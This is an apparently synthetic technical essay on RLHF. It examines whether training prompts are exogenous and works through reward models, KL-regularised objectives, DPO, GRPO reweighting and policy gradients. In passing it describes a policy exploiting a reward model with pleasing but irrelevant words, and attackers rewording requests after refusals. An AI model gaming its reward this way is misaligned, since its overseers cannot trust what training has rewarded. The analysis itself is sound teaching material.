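# Exogenous prompts in RLHF: what the assumption simplifies and how it fails

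## How RLHF uses prompts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. The model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a reply. For many prompts, such as a request for a short story or career advice, nobody can write a rule that separates good replies from bad ones, but most people can read two replies and pick the one they prefer. Developers collect many such choices, fit a scoring model to them, and adjust the language model so its replies score higher. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. Developers still use RLHF in 2026, usually as one of several training stages.

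RLHF requires both prompts and human judgements. Its standard mathematical form treats the prompts as exogenous, meaning that the model's behaviour has no effect on which prompts it receives. This assumption is convenient but slightly odd for a model that people talk to every day, because they choose what to ask partly based on the answers they got before. How much this matters depends on where the prompts enter the procedure.

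### From prompts to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the InstructGPT pipeline, which most later work adapts. The pipeline begins with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word of internet text.

1. Developers assemble a set of prompts. A prompt is everything in the model's input before it starts to reply, so it can include earlier turns of a conversation as well as the latest message.
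2. Hired workers write good replies to some of the prompts, and developers fine-tune the pretrained model on these demonstrations. The result is the starting model for everything that follows.
3. The model generates several different replies to each prompt in a second dataset, and workers rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their workers between four and nine replies at a time. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons, all between replies to the same prompt.
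4. Developers train a reward model on the comparisons. This is a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a reply y.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards replies with a high r(x, y). This step needs a third dataset that consists of prompts alone, because the reward model now does the judging.

Step 4 requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If y₁ and y₂ are two replies to x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ is

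P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here ≻ means "is preferable to", exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points about 95%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the reply that won the comparison and y_l is the one that lost.

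A probabilistic formula suits the data because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' workers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models were about 72% accurate at predicting the choices of the workers who had supplied their training data, and about 70% accurate for other workers. The formula is still an assumption, though, because no set of scores can represent a crowd that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) report in *REBEL*, a paper on a simpler training algorithm, that they frequently see such circular preferences in practice.

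### The objective

By step 5 the literature has usually stopped calling the language model a model and calls it a policy, written π: a rule that gives each possible reply y a probability π(y|x) for each prompt x. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest value of

J(π) = E_{x∼D} [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ]

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula in this form, with slightly different letters. E stands for an average. D is the prompt distribution, or how often each prompt occurs, and x∼D means that the training program draws x according to those frequencies. For each x, the program then draws a reply y from the policy, written y∼π(·|x), and r(x, y) is the score of that reply. So the first part of the formula is the average score of the policy's replies to prompts from D.

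The second part is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. It is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here the divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over replies that the new policy gives, and it is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible replies, with rewards 1 and 0, and that the starting model gives each of them half the time. A new policy that gives the better reply 90% of the time raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.37. If β is 0.5, the penalty is about 0.18, which is less than the 0.4 gain in reward, so the change is an improvement overall. If β is 2, the penalty is about 0.74, and the policy would have done better not to change.

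Developers use the KL term because the reward model only approximates what people like. Without it, as Xiong and colleagues note, a policy can learn to repeat pleasing but irrelevant words that the reward model happens to score highly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI left the KL term out of the reinforcement learning stage, and that this caused neither instability nor over-optimisation. The rewards came largely from automatic checks of mathematics, code and explicit constraints, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Developers can therefore set β to zero, but D is harder to do without, because a policy needs a prompt to reply to.

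In the formula, the policy π appears under the average over replies and inside the KL term, but not under the average over prompts. Ouyang and colleagues' notation is a little less precise, because they write the pair (x, y) as drawn from a single distribution with the policy in its subscript. Their description of the training environment makes the meaning clear, since the environment picks a customer's prompt at random and only the reply comes from the policy.

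The same division appears in the software. *G-Core* (2025), which describes a system for running RLHF at scale, breaks each round of training into four stages, none of which produces a prompt. First, the policy generates replies to a batch of prompts. The reward model then scores the replies. Next, the program computes the other quantities the update needs, such as the probability of each reply under the starting model. Finally, the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters, and the next batch arrives.

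### Why a whole reply counts as one action

Ouyang and colleagues call their training set-up a "bandit environment", meaning a contextual bandit. In each round of a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees one context, takes one action and receives one reward, and the action has no effect on later contexts. A bookseller at a railway station faces a similar problem. A traveller says what she likes to read (the context), he recommends a book (the action), and she enjoys it or doesn't (the reward). She then leaves on her train, and his recommendation doesn't affect who comes to the counter next, so he only has to learn which book suits which request.

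A Markov decision process (MDP) is the more general problem, in which each action also affects the next state. For example, when a doctor adjusts a patient's blood-pressure medicine at monthly visits, today's dose partly determines the patient's condition at the next visit. The best dose today therefore depends on the visits still to come, and a dose that brings quick relief may be the wrong one.

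A language model writes a reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token changes what can sensibly follow, so the model at first seems more like the doctor. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) starts by describing the model as observing the text so far and choosing the next token as its action, which makes a 500-token reply 500 decisions in a row. Two features of the set-up let researchers treat those decisions as one.

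The first is that adding a token to a text always yields that text plus the token. Gao and colleagues argue that when transitions are deterministic in this way, the sequence of actions determines every state along the way, so a separate record of the states adds nothing and the entire sequence can count as a single "arm" of the slot machine. The second is that the reward model scores only the finished reply. Lambert and Calandra point out that RLHF also applies no discount for delay and takes no further action on the prompt after the score is in. The total reward over the 500 small decisions is then r(x, y), the reward for the one large decision.

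Treating each complete reply as one arm of a bandit creates an enormous number of arms. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies. The policy still generates replies token by token, so nobody has to list the options, which makes their number less of a problem.

The folding works only if the model writes all the text between the prompt and the score. If a user replies or a search engine returns results partway through, the next state also depends on text the model did not write. RLHF can still treat a conversation as a bandit problem by including the earlier turns in x as a finished transcript and scoring only the reply to the last message. Ettinger and colleagues built their multi-turn comparisons in a similar way, using two versions of a conversation that differ only in the final turn. This setup does not model what a user might have said after that turn.

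This is also why Lambert and Calandra say that RLHF lacks an environment in the usual reinforcement learning sense. The policy gets prompts from a list and scores from a reward model, but it has nothing like the room that a robot's actions change during training.

### Where the prompts come from

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI needed plain requests of the kind an assistant should handle, but customers seldom sent these to GPT-3. So Ouyang and colleagues asked their workers to write the first prompts. Some were tasks the workers invented, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some were based on use cases that customers had named when they applied for access. OpenAI trained early InstructGPT models on demonstrations and put them on the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. It then collected the prompts customers typed there, showing them a recurring notice that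 their data might be used for training.

The developers removed near-duplicates, capped each user at 200 prompts and filtered personal information out of the training data. This left about 13,000 training prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The demonstration and comparison sets mixed customers' prompts with the workers' own. The reinforcement learning set contained only customers' prompts, which they had written to an earlier version of InstructGPT.

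Ouyang and colleagues reasoned that prompts meant for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they also compared the models on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, which were generally not written as instructions. Workers preferred InstructGPT on both sets of prompts. The two models had attracted visibly different prompts, even though the same company offered both. We can't tell from the comparison whether the same customers wrote differently to each model or whether each model drew different customers.

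Few open projects today collect prompts from their own users in this way, and many reuse public collections. A well-documented case is Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from September 2026 with eight training stages, the last of which is RLHF. The team considered three public datasets of human preferences as sources of prompts. One of them, HelpSteer3, offered more varied tasks, but the reward model had trouble scoring replies to them. In trial runs, reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team settled on 75,815 filtered prompts from HH-RLHF, after an unfiltered version had damaged the model's coding. They trained on only the prompts, not the human choices in the dataset, and used an existing open reward model to score the policy's fresh replies.

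This example shows that the reward model and the policy may be trained on different prompts, so a single letter D can stand for two distributions. Chang and colleagues chose among the candidates largely by where the reward model gave usable scores, and resemblance to what users will eventually ask was not the deciding factor.

Other projects use the same collections. Nvidia trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on HelpSteer3, parts of a dataset from LMArena, and some newer human preference data. LMArena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes its RLHF prompts from HelpSteer3, a subset of the LMArena data, and synthetic safety prompts.

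Olmo 3 is the most fully documented of these projects, but it is a borderline case of RLHF because Ettinger and colleagues made their preference pairs without human judges, largely by assuming that a large model's reply is better than a small model's. People still supplied some of the prompts. Of the 104,869 prompts in the reinforcement learning set for the reasoning version, 7,129 come from WildChat, a public log of conversations between users and a chatbot. Raw logs like this reflect the habits of their users. In an intermediate set of 57,819 general prompts, one fictional character appeared 1,284 times, and the developers limited every character to ten appearances.

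They also let the model's performance affect which prompts it was trained on. Before training the smaller reasoning model, they had it answer each prompt eight times and removed the prompts it solved more than 62.5% of the time. For the larger one, the training program filled its batches only with prompts on which the model's replies earned different rewards, since identical rewards give no training signal. So a policy's performance can change how often an existing prompt counts in training, but it can't reword a prompt or add one.

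That limit also holds for InstructGPT and Rufus-Air. During RLHF, the training code samples prompts from a stored list, and the policy's replies cannot add to it. But the Playground customers whose prompts are on InstructGPT's list were using an earlier InstructGPT when they wrote them, and some had presumably just read its last answer and were trying again.

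## What it means for prompts to be exogenous

Prompts are exogenous if changing the policy, while keeping the users, the website, the week and everything else the same, would not change how often each kind of prompt arrives. If some prompts would become more or less common, the prompts are at least partly endogenous. For example, when a customer retypes a question because the last answer was poor, that prompt depends on the model.

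Let D_π be the distribution of prompts that policy π would receive. Prompts are exogenous if D_π is the same for every policy the developers might use. The RLHF objective can then use a single distribution D.

Watching prompts change over time doesn't show whether they are exogenous. Suppose a company releases a new model every September, just as homework questions surge. The policy and the prompts change together, but the school year causes the surge, and the old model would have received the same questions. The policy can also influence prompts without any visible change. If two successive models both refuse medical questions, users may have stopped asking them long ago. Replacing one model with the other then doesn't change the prompts, though a model that answered medical questions might bring them back.

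### Replaying a log

*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) studies problems such as how a cloud company should place virtual machines (rented shares of a computer) on its physical servers. Each placement changes how much room is left on a server but has no direct effect on which requests customers send next. Those later requests largely determine whether the placement was good.

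This is called an Exo-MDP, a Markov decision process whose state has two parts. The endogenous part responds to actions, and here it is the free room on each server. The exogenous part is the sequence of inputs ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, which here are the customers' requests.

1. The agent chooses an action aₜ. It knows the current endogenous state and all the earlier inputs, which together make up the state sₜ.
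2. A new input ξₜ arrives. Its distribution, P(ξₜ | ξ₁, …, ξₜ₋₁), may depend on earlier inputs but doesn't depend on any action.
3. The endogenous state changes to f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ), and the agent receives the reward r(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ).

Sinclair and colleagues assume that the agent knows f and r, so the only unknown is the distribution of future inputs. The company can therefore use a log of past inputs to evaluate a policy that has never run. It starts the policy from the beginning of the log, feeds it the recorded requests in order, and calculates every state and reward. This works no matter which policy was running when the company made the log.

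Their smallest example is a sailor who must choose between two routes before learning which way the wind will blow. The wind comes from the east 49% of the time, in which case route 1 takes 100 units of time and route 2 takes 1. Otherwise it comes from the west, and route 1 takes 50 and route 2 takes 51. On average, route 1 takes 74.5 and route 2 takes 26.5. A sailor who has always taken route 1 but kept a record of the wind can work out how long route 2 would have taken each day, because the choice of route doesn't affect the wind.

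This gives a practical test of whether prompts are exogenous, which is whether replaying the logged prompts against a different policy would give a fair estimate of how that policy would have done. The estimate is fair only if the new policy would have received those prompts in about the same proportions. RLHF training is a very simple case, in which the prompt is the exogenous input and no endogenous state carries over from one prompt to the next. Unlike the sailor, the policy sees the exogenous input before it acts.

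A replay also needs rewards for the new policy's replies. A user's thumbs-up in the log can't be used for this because the user was judging the old reply. A reward model can score any reply, so Chang and colleagues could reuse old prompts without the human choices that came with them.

A replay can fail even when the inputs are exogenous, because the log may be incomplete. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a shop that records its sales but can't observe the full demand. If 15 customers want a product and the shop has ten in stock, the log shows ten sales. Using that log to evaluate a policy that stocks 20 would underestimate the policy's sales, even though the shop's stocking decisions didn't affect what customers wanted. A chatbot that turns people away at busy times has the same problem if it logs only the requests it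 serves.

### What exogeneity leaves open

Exogenous prompts don't have to be fixed. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a)

where e is the endogenous part of the state, x is the exogenous part, a is the action, and a prime marks the next value. The next x depends on the current x, and neither a nor e affects it. Their example is a mobile phone network whose operator adjusts its settings so that fewer customers suffer from low bandwidth. Demand on the network rises and falls with news, special events and traffic accidents, and it does so whatever settings the operator chooses.

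Questions about tax returns rise before the filing deadline and fall after it. This seasonal drift is exogenous if it would be the same under every policy, since exogenous prompts can still change from month to month. A log from the busy month gives a fair comparison of two policies for that month, but it may be a poor guide to how either will do later in the year.

Independent sampling is a further assumption. The model in *Exploiting Exogenous Structure* draws each input independently from a single distribution, whereas Sinclair and colleagues let the next input depend on all the previous ones. On election night, one question about a close result makes another more likely, regardless of which chatbot people use. Prompts can also be independent without being exogenous. A model known for good code may attract more programmers, even if their questions are unrelated to one another.

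Prompts can be exogenous even if developers don't know their distribution. Requests to the cloud service in Sinclair and colleagues' data follow daily and weekly patterns but fluctuate sharply over short periods, which makes them hard to forecast. A chatbot company may be just as unsure what people will ask next month, yet have no reason to think its model's replies will affect what they ask.

Exogenous inputs can still slow learning. In the phone network, a good setting can look bad because it was in use during a football match, and the learning algorithm needs many trials to average this out. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023) also finds that such uncontrolled variation can slow learning. Ignoring the inputs doesn't always solve the problem. Sinclair and colleagues point out that filtering customers' requests out of the cloud problem would produce a very poor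 policy, because it would ignore demand. Similarly, a chatbot that ignored its prompts would have to send everyone the same reply.

### In training and in the world

Saying that RLHF uses a fixed prompt distribution can mean either of two things. It can mean that prompts are exogenous to the training computation, which is to say that the training program would draw the same prompts, equally often, whatever the policy replied. It can also mean that prompts are exogenous in the world, so that people would send the same messages even if the company deployed a different model.

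In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe classical RLHF as optimisation for a fixed prompt distribution. They are clearly referring to the training computation, which draws prompts from a list prepared in advance. Reading the code is enough to check this, and a program that shuffles a stored list and works through it fits the description.

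The code can't show whether prompts are exogenous in the world, because that depends on how people behave. A company could randomly assign new users to one of two models and compare what the two groups ask. Even this would miss some effects, since users in different groups talk to each other and read the same articles about the product.

Either claim can be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse because the same letter D stands for both the training prompts and the prompts that developers hope the model will handle well. A model trained entirely on a stored list of prompts can still annoy its users into rephrasing their requests. Conversely, some recent training methods choose prompts according to the policy's performance, even though no user has reacted to it. Neither claim guarantees that the training prompts resemble users' prompts. Lambert and Calandra say that the preference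 data behind reward models come from a closed distribution that doesn't match end users, and this could be true even if no model had ever influenced a prompt.

### Sorting the cases

| Case | Exogenous to training? | Exogenous in the world? |
|---|---|---|
| A news event changes what people ask | Yes, with a stored list | Yes, unless the model caused the news |
| A pool of prompts from an earlier model's users | Yes | No, with respect to the earlier model |
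| The second message of a chat | Yes, as part of a stored transcript | No |
| An attack fixed in advance | Yes | Yes |
| An attack adapted to the model's replies | Only if training uses a saved copy | No |
| Training that reweights prompts by current success | No | Unaffected by the reweighting |

The exception in the first row does happen. If a chatbot gives a ridiculous answer and a newspaper prints it, thousands of people may ask the same question to see for themselves. A policy that had answered sensibly would not have received those prompts.

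Whether a pool of old prompts is exogenous depends on which policy we imagine replacing. If OpenAI had trained a different policy on InstructGPT's prompts, the list would have been the same, because customers had already typed them. If it had put a different early model on the Playground, those customers might have typed something else. The list was exogenous to the training run but not to the earlier model. If a company repeats this for several releases, each model trains on prompts that users wrote for its predecessor. Every run then passes the replay test, even though the company's own models gradually change the prompts it collects.

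The user's second message in a chat is endogenous because it usually responds to the model's reply. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat as an MDP in which the state is the conversation so far, the action is the model's reply, and the user's response produces the next state. Storing the transcript makes the message exogenous to training because its text is then fixed, but it still follows a reply that the new policy might never have given.

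Adversarial prompts can be exogenous. A list of trick questions written before anyone has seen the model is the same for every policy. Once an attacker reads a refusal and rewords the request, the next prompt depends on the policy. Developers often save the prompts that worked and train on them later. The saved list is exogenous to that training run, but it reflects the old model's weaknesses, which the new model may not share.

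### Prompts that depend on the policy without any users

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, study training in which a program checks each reply and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A prompt's pass rate, p(x), is the probability that the current policy answers it correctly. The base pool of prompts, d₀, stays the same throughout. Many training methods, however, give each prompt a weight w(x) that depends on its pass rate. On average, doubling a prompt's weight has the same effect on an update as making it occur twice as often, so the effective prompt distribution is

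d(x) = d₀(x) · w(x) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Since w depends on the policy, d does too.

Some algorithms do this without an explicit weighting rule. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is widely used to train reasoning models, samples a group of replies to each prompt. It takes each reply's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect. In an idealised version, with an unlimited number of replies and no cap on how far one update can move the policy, it gives each prompt a weight of

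w(x) = 1 / √(p(x)(1 − p(x)))

This weight is smallest when the policy is right half the time, and it grows as the pass rate approaches zero or one. Suppose the pool contains two equally common prompts, and the policy answers the first correctly 50% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Their weights are 2 and about 3.3, so their effective shares are 37.5% and 62.5%. If training raises the first prompt's pass rate to 90% as well, both shares become 50%. The policy's improvement has changed the effective distribution, although the pool is the same.

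Sun and colleagues call this a "policy-reweighted contextual bandit". It is still a bandit problem, but the distribution that training optimises over changes with the policy. They warn that many of the usual standards for judging bandit algorithms depend on a fixed distribution of contexts, so they don't carry over.

Whether these prompts count as endogenous depends partly on how we describe training. We can describe the idealised GRPO update as raising the average pass rate p(x) over a changing distribution of prompts, or as raising the average of 2 arcsin √p(x) over the fixed pool. Both descriptions give the same parameter update. Under the second, the prompts are exogenous and only the objective is unusual. The second description also shows that the policy gains nothing by failing one prompt to give another more weight, because 2 arcsin √p(x) always rises with the pass rate.

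Sun and colleagues' method, CurveRL, is harder to describe this way. They report that it consistently outperformed GRPO on several reasoning benchmarks. It weights a prompt by where its pass rate ranks among all the others and by how many prompts have similar pass rates. A prompt's weight can change because the policy has improved on different prompts, so a fixed function of each prompt's own pass rate can't reproduce it. A replay with another policy can safely reuse the base pool but not the weights from the original run, because that policy would have produced different weights.

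Ye and colleagues go beyond reweighting and generate new prompts during training. Their method, eva, scores the current policy's replies to each prompt and measures the gap between the best score and the worst or average score. A large gap suggests that the policy can do well on the prompt but doesn't do so reliably. Eva favors prompts with large gaps, has a language model write variations on them, and trains the policy on the results. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries, this raised the win rate of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 51.6% to 60.1% with one training algorithm and from 52.6% to 62.4% with another.

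A different policy would have left different gaps and ended up with different prompts, so eva's training prompts are endogenous in a stronger sense than CurveRL's. Ye and colleagues use a separate symbol for the true target distribution, the prompts on which the policy should eventually do well. This distribution may be unknown, but nothing in their formulation makes it depend on the policy, so they still assume that prompts in the world are exogenous.

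### "Exogenous feedback"

Some of the RLHF literature uses "exogenous" in nearly the opposite sense. Lambert and Calandra use "exogenous feedback" to mean the loop in which developers deploy a model, collect data from its users and retrain the reward model on that data. The term comes from *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper that distinguishes three kinds of feedback and illustrates them with heating.

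An ordinary thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is cold, which is control feedback. A smart thermostat also learns from experience how quickly to turn it on, which is behavioural feedback. If millions of smart thermostats change what people regard as a comfortable home, or alter a region's demand for electricity, that is exogenous feedback. Gilbert and colleagues call it exogenous because it happens outside the formal model that the designers gave the learning algorithm, even though the thermostats cause it. By the definition used here, an effect of this kind on a chatbot's prompts is endogenous, because a different policy would have produced different prompts.

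*Reward Reports* applies the same term to chatbots, whose effects already reach web search, content recommendation and many kinds of writing. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues argue that the term improves on the more familiar "distribution shift" by drawing attention to the deployed system's part in causing the shift. They add that an agent able to predict these effects could in principle include them in its planning, though they doubt this is feasible. The feedback would then no longer be exogenous in their sense, even if users behaved exactly as before.

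The categories in *Reward Reports* also suggest that Lambert and Calandra's label is a little too broad. The paper counts updating a deployed model to suit its environment as behavioural feedback, which seems to include retraining on user data. Only the change in what users do is exogenous feedback, and it can begin before the developers retrain the model.

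## What fixed prompts make simple

When the prompt distribution D is the same for every policy, we can split the RLHF objective into a separate problem for each prompt and solve each one exactly.

### One problem per prompt

The objective is a weighted sum over prompts:

J(π) = Σₓ D(x) · Jₓ(π)

Jₓ(π) = E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

Each Jₓ depends only on the probabilities that the policy gives to replies to x. If we can choose those probabilities separately for every prompt, we can maximise the whole sum by maximising each Jₓ. The weight D(x) is positive, so it doesn't change where Jₓ has its maximum.

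Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution, which they take from earlier work:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible reply y, which makes the probabilities add up to one. So the best policy is the starting model with each reply reweighted according to its reward. A reply that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

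To check the solution, take the logarithm of both sides and rearrange:

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for the reward in Jₓ makes the starting model cancel, which leaves

Jₓ(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) )

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

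Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, with rewards 1 and 0, that are equally likely under the starting model. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the better reply's probability by e (about 2.718), giving 1.359, and leaves the other's at 0.5. Dividing by their sum gives the better reply a probability of 0.731. With β = 0.5 it would be 0.881, and with β = 2 it would be 0.622. In the earlier calculation for β = 2, jumping to 90% was worse than staying at 50%. Moving to about 62% is better than either.

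Suppose we add a second prompt, also with two equally likely replies, whose rewards are 3 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives its better reply a probability of 0.953. If the two prompts are equally common, the highest possible value of J is 1.49. If the first prompt makes up 90% of the mix, the highest value falls to 0.79. The best policy is the same for both mixes, giving the better reply a probability of 0.731 on the first prompt and 0.953 on the second. J falls only because the second prompt, where the policy can gain more, is rarer, so developers can't compare policies by their average scores on different mixes of prompts.

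D still matters in other ways. If it gives a prompt no weight at all, every way of answering that prompt is equally good by the objective. It also determines the cost of falling short, because the equation above implies

J(π*) − J(π) = β · E_{x∼D} [ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) ) ]

A policy that handles one prompt badly loses little expected reward if the prompt is rare. This matters for real language models, which use the same parameters for all prompts and may have to give up some quality on one to improve on another. The derivation also treats r as given, though the reward model was trained on comparisons from a particular set of prompts.

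If the prompts were endogenous, the weights D_π(x) would depend on the policy, which would link the separate problems. A worse answer to one prompt could raise the total by increasing the frequency of another prompt on which the policy scores well.

### Prompt offsets and DPO

Suppose we add an amount f(x), a prompt offset, to the reward of every reply to x. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, and the offset cancels:

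[r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The new scores therefore fit people's choices exactly as well as the old ones. This also holds for the usual model for rankings of several replies. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such an offset.

As a result, we can't compare rewards across prompts. A score of 4 for a recipe and 2 for a poem doesn't show that the recipe was a better answer, since another reward model could fit the same data with those numbers reversed. Developers usually adopt a convention, such as shifting the rewards so that the starting model's replies average zero.

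The offset doesn't change the best policy either. It multiplies both the numerator of π* and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels. In the example, an offset of 10 turns the rewards 1 and 0 into 11 and 10, and the better reply's probability is still 0.731. J goes up by the average of f(x) over D, which is the same for every policy.

Only this last step relies on exogenous prompts. The offset cancels in the comparisons because both replies answer the same prompt, wherever that prompt came from. It cancels in the objective because no policy can make prompts with large offsets more common. This no longer holds when a reply affects the next prompt in a conversation.

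Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the training method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, depends on this cancellation. The formula for π* is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply. But in the rearranged formula for the reward, β log Z(x) is the same for all replies to x, so it is a prompt offset. When we put that formula into the Bradley–Terry model, it disappears:

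P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β log[π*(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] )

DPO expresses the probability of people's choices in terms of the best policy π* and the starting model π₀, with no separate reward model. It then replaces π* with the policy in training, π, and adjusts that policy's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss is the same as the one for a reward model, with β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] in place of r(x, y).

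In the two-reply example, the log ratios for the best policy are log(0.731/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.269/0.5) = −0.62. They differ by 1, the same as the gap in reward. Each log ratio is the reply's reward, 1 or 0, minus log Z(x), which is 0.62. If the rewards had been 11 and 10, log Z(x) would have been 10.62 and the log ratios would have been the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every set of equivalent reward functions includes one that can be written using such log ratios, so DPO can represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can.

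Unlike standard RLHF, DPO trains only on prompts that come with comparisons, and it doesn't need to generate replies during training. Both methods have the same ideal solution for given preferences, but finite data and imperfect optimisation can lead to different policies. Rafailov and colleagues compared the two on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. Their largest models had only 6 billion parameters.

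### The policy gradient

Standard RLHF improves the policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises J fastest. That direction is the gradient, ∇J. Let R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] be the reward after the penalty. With fixed prompts,

∇J = E_{x∼D, y∼π(·|x)} [ R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

The term ∇log π(y|x) is the direction of parameter change that makes reply y more likely. The training program draws a prompt, generates a reply and moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to R. It needs a supply of prompts, but it needs no information about what led people to write them.

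If D changed with the policy, the product rule would add another term:

Σₓ ∇D_π(x) · Jₓ(π)

This term would push the policy towards replies that make high-scoring prompts more common. To calculate it, developers would need to know how a small change in the model's parameters affects what people ask, and they can't learn that from a stored list of prompts.

Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, compares the RLHF gradient with the gradient for a general Markov decision process. In the general case, the learner must sample states as often as the current policy would visit them, and estimating those frequencies takes many steps of interaction. It must also replace the immediate reward with the total reward expected from that point on, because part of an action's value comes from the states it leads to, whereas in RLHF only the reply's own reward counts.

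The gradient also lets developers subtract a baseline b(x) from the reward, as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled reply. The subtraction has no effect on average:

E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ b(x) · ∇log π(y|x) ] = b(x) · ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = b(x) · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all replies always add up to one, so their sum can't change. Baselines are also valid in a general Markov decision process, where the learner subtracts them from the expected total reward rather than from a single reward.

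A good baseline makes training less noisy. Consider the earlier two-reply prompt at the start of training, when the KL term is still zero. If a single parameter controls the log-odds of the better reply, ∇log π is 0.5 for that reply and −0.5 for the worse one.

| Rewards | Baseline | Update after the better reply | Update after the worse reply | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
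| 11 and 10 | None | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The offset of 10 doesn't change the average update, but it makes single updates vary 21 times as much, and averaging out the extra noise would take 441 times as many replies. An offset that doesn't change the solution can therefore still make it much harder to find. Rafailov and colleagues make the same point about β log Z(x), which doesn't affect the best policy but could make the gradient very noisy unless it is subtracted.

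Nobody knows the ideal baseline for each prompt, so training methods estimate one, and Cai lists several ways to do it. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) generates a group of replies to the same prompt and sets each reply's baseline to the average reward of the others. ReMax uses the reward of the reply the policy produces when it always chooses the most probable next token. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the reply being scored. Including that reply breaks the rule slightly, but in a group of N replies it only multiplies the average update by (N − 1)/N.

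Fixed prompts also remove an approximation from PPO. To be efficient, PPO makes several updates using one batch of data that an older policy generated. In a general Markov decision process, the updated policy would have visited slightly different states from those in the batch. Cai reproduces a bound on the resulting error that is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on rewards one step later. In RLHF no later step counts, so γ is zero and the error disappears. The old batch still contains the wrong mixture of replies, but PPO can correct for this using the probability of each reply under both policies. It couldn't correct the mixture of users' prompts in the same way, because it has no such probabilities for them.

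### How far apart two policies are

The KL term in the RLHF objective compares the policy with the starting model one prompt at a time and then averages. We could instead compare everything that the two policies would produce, as joint distributions over prompts and replies. With fixed prompts, the probability of a pair (x, y) is D(x)π(y|x) for one and D(x)π₀(y|x) for the other. D cancels inside the logarithm:

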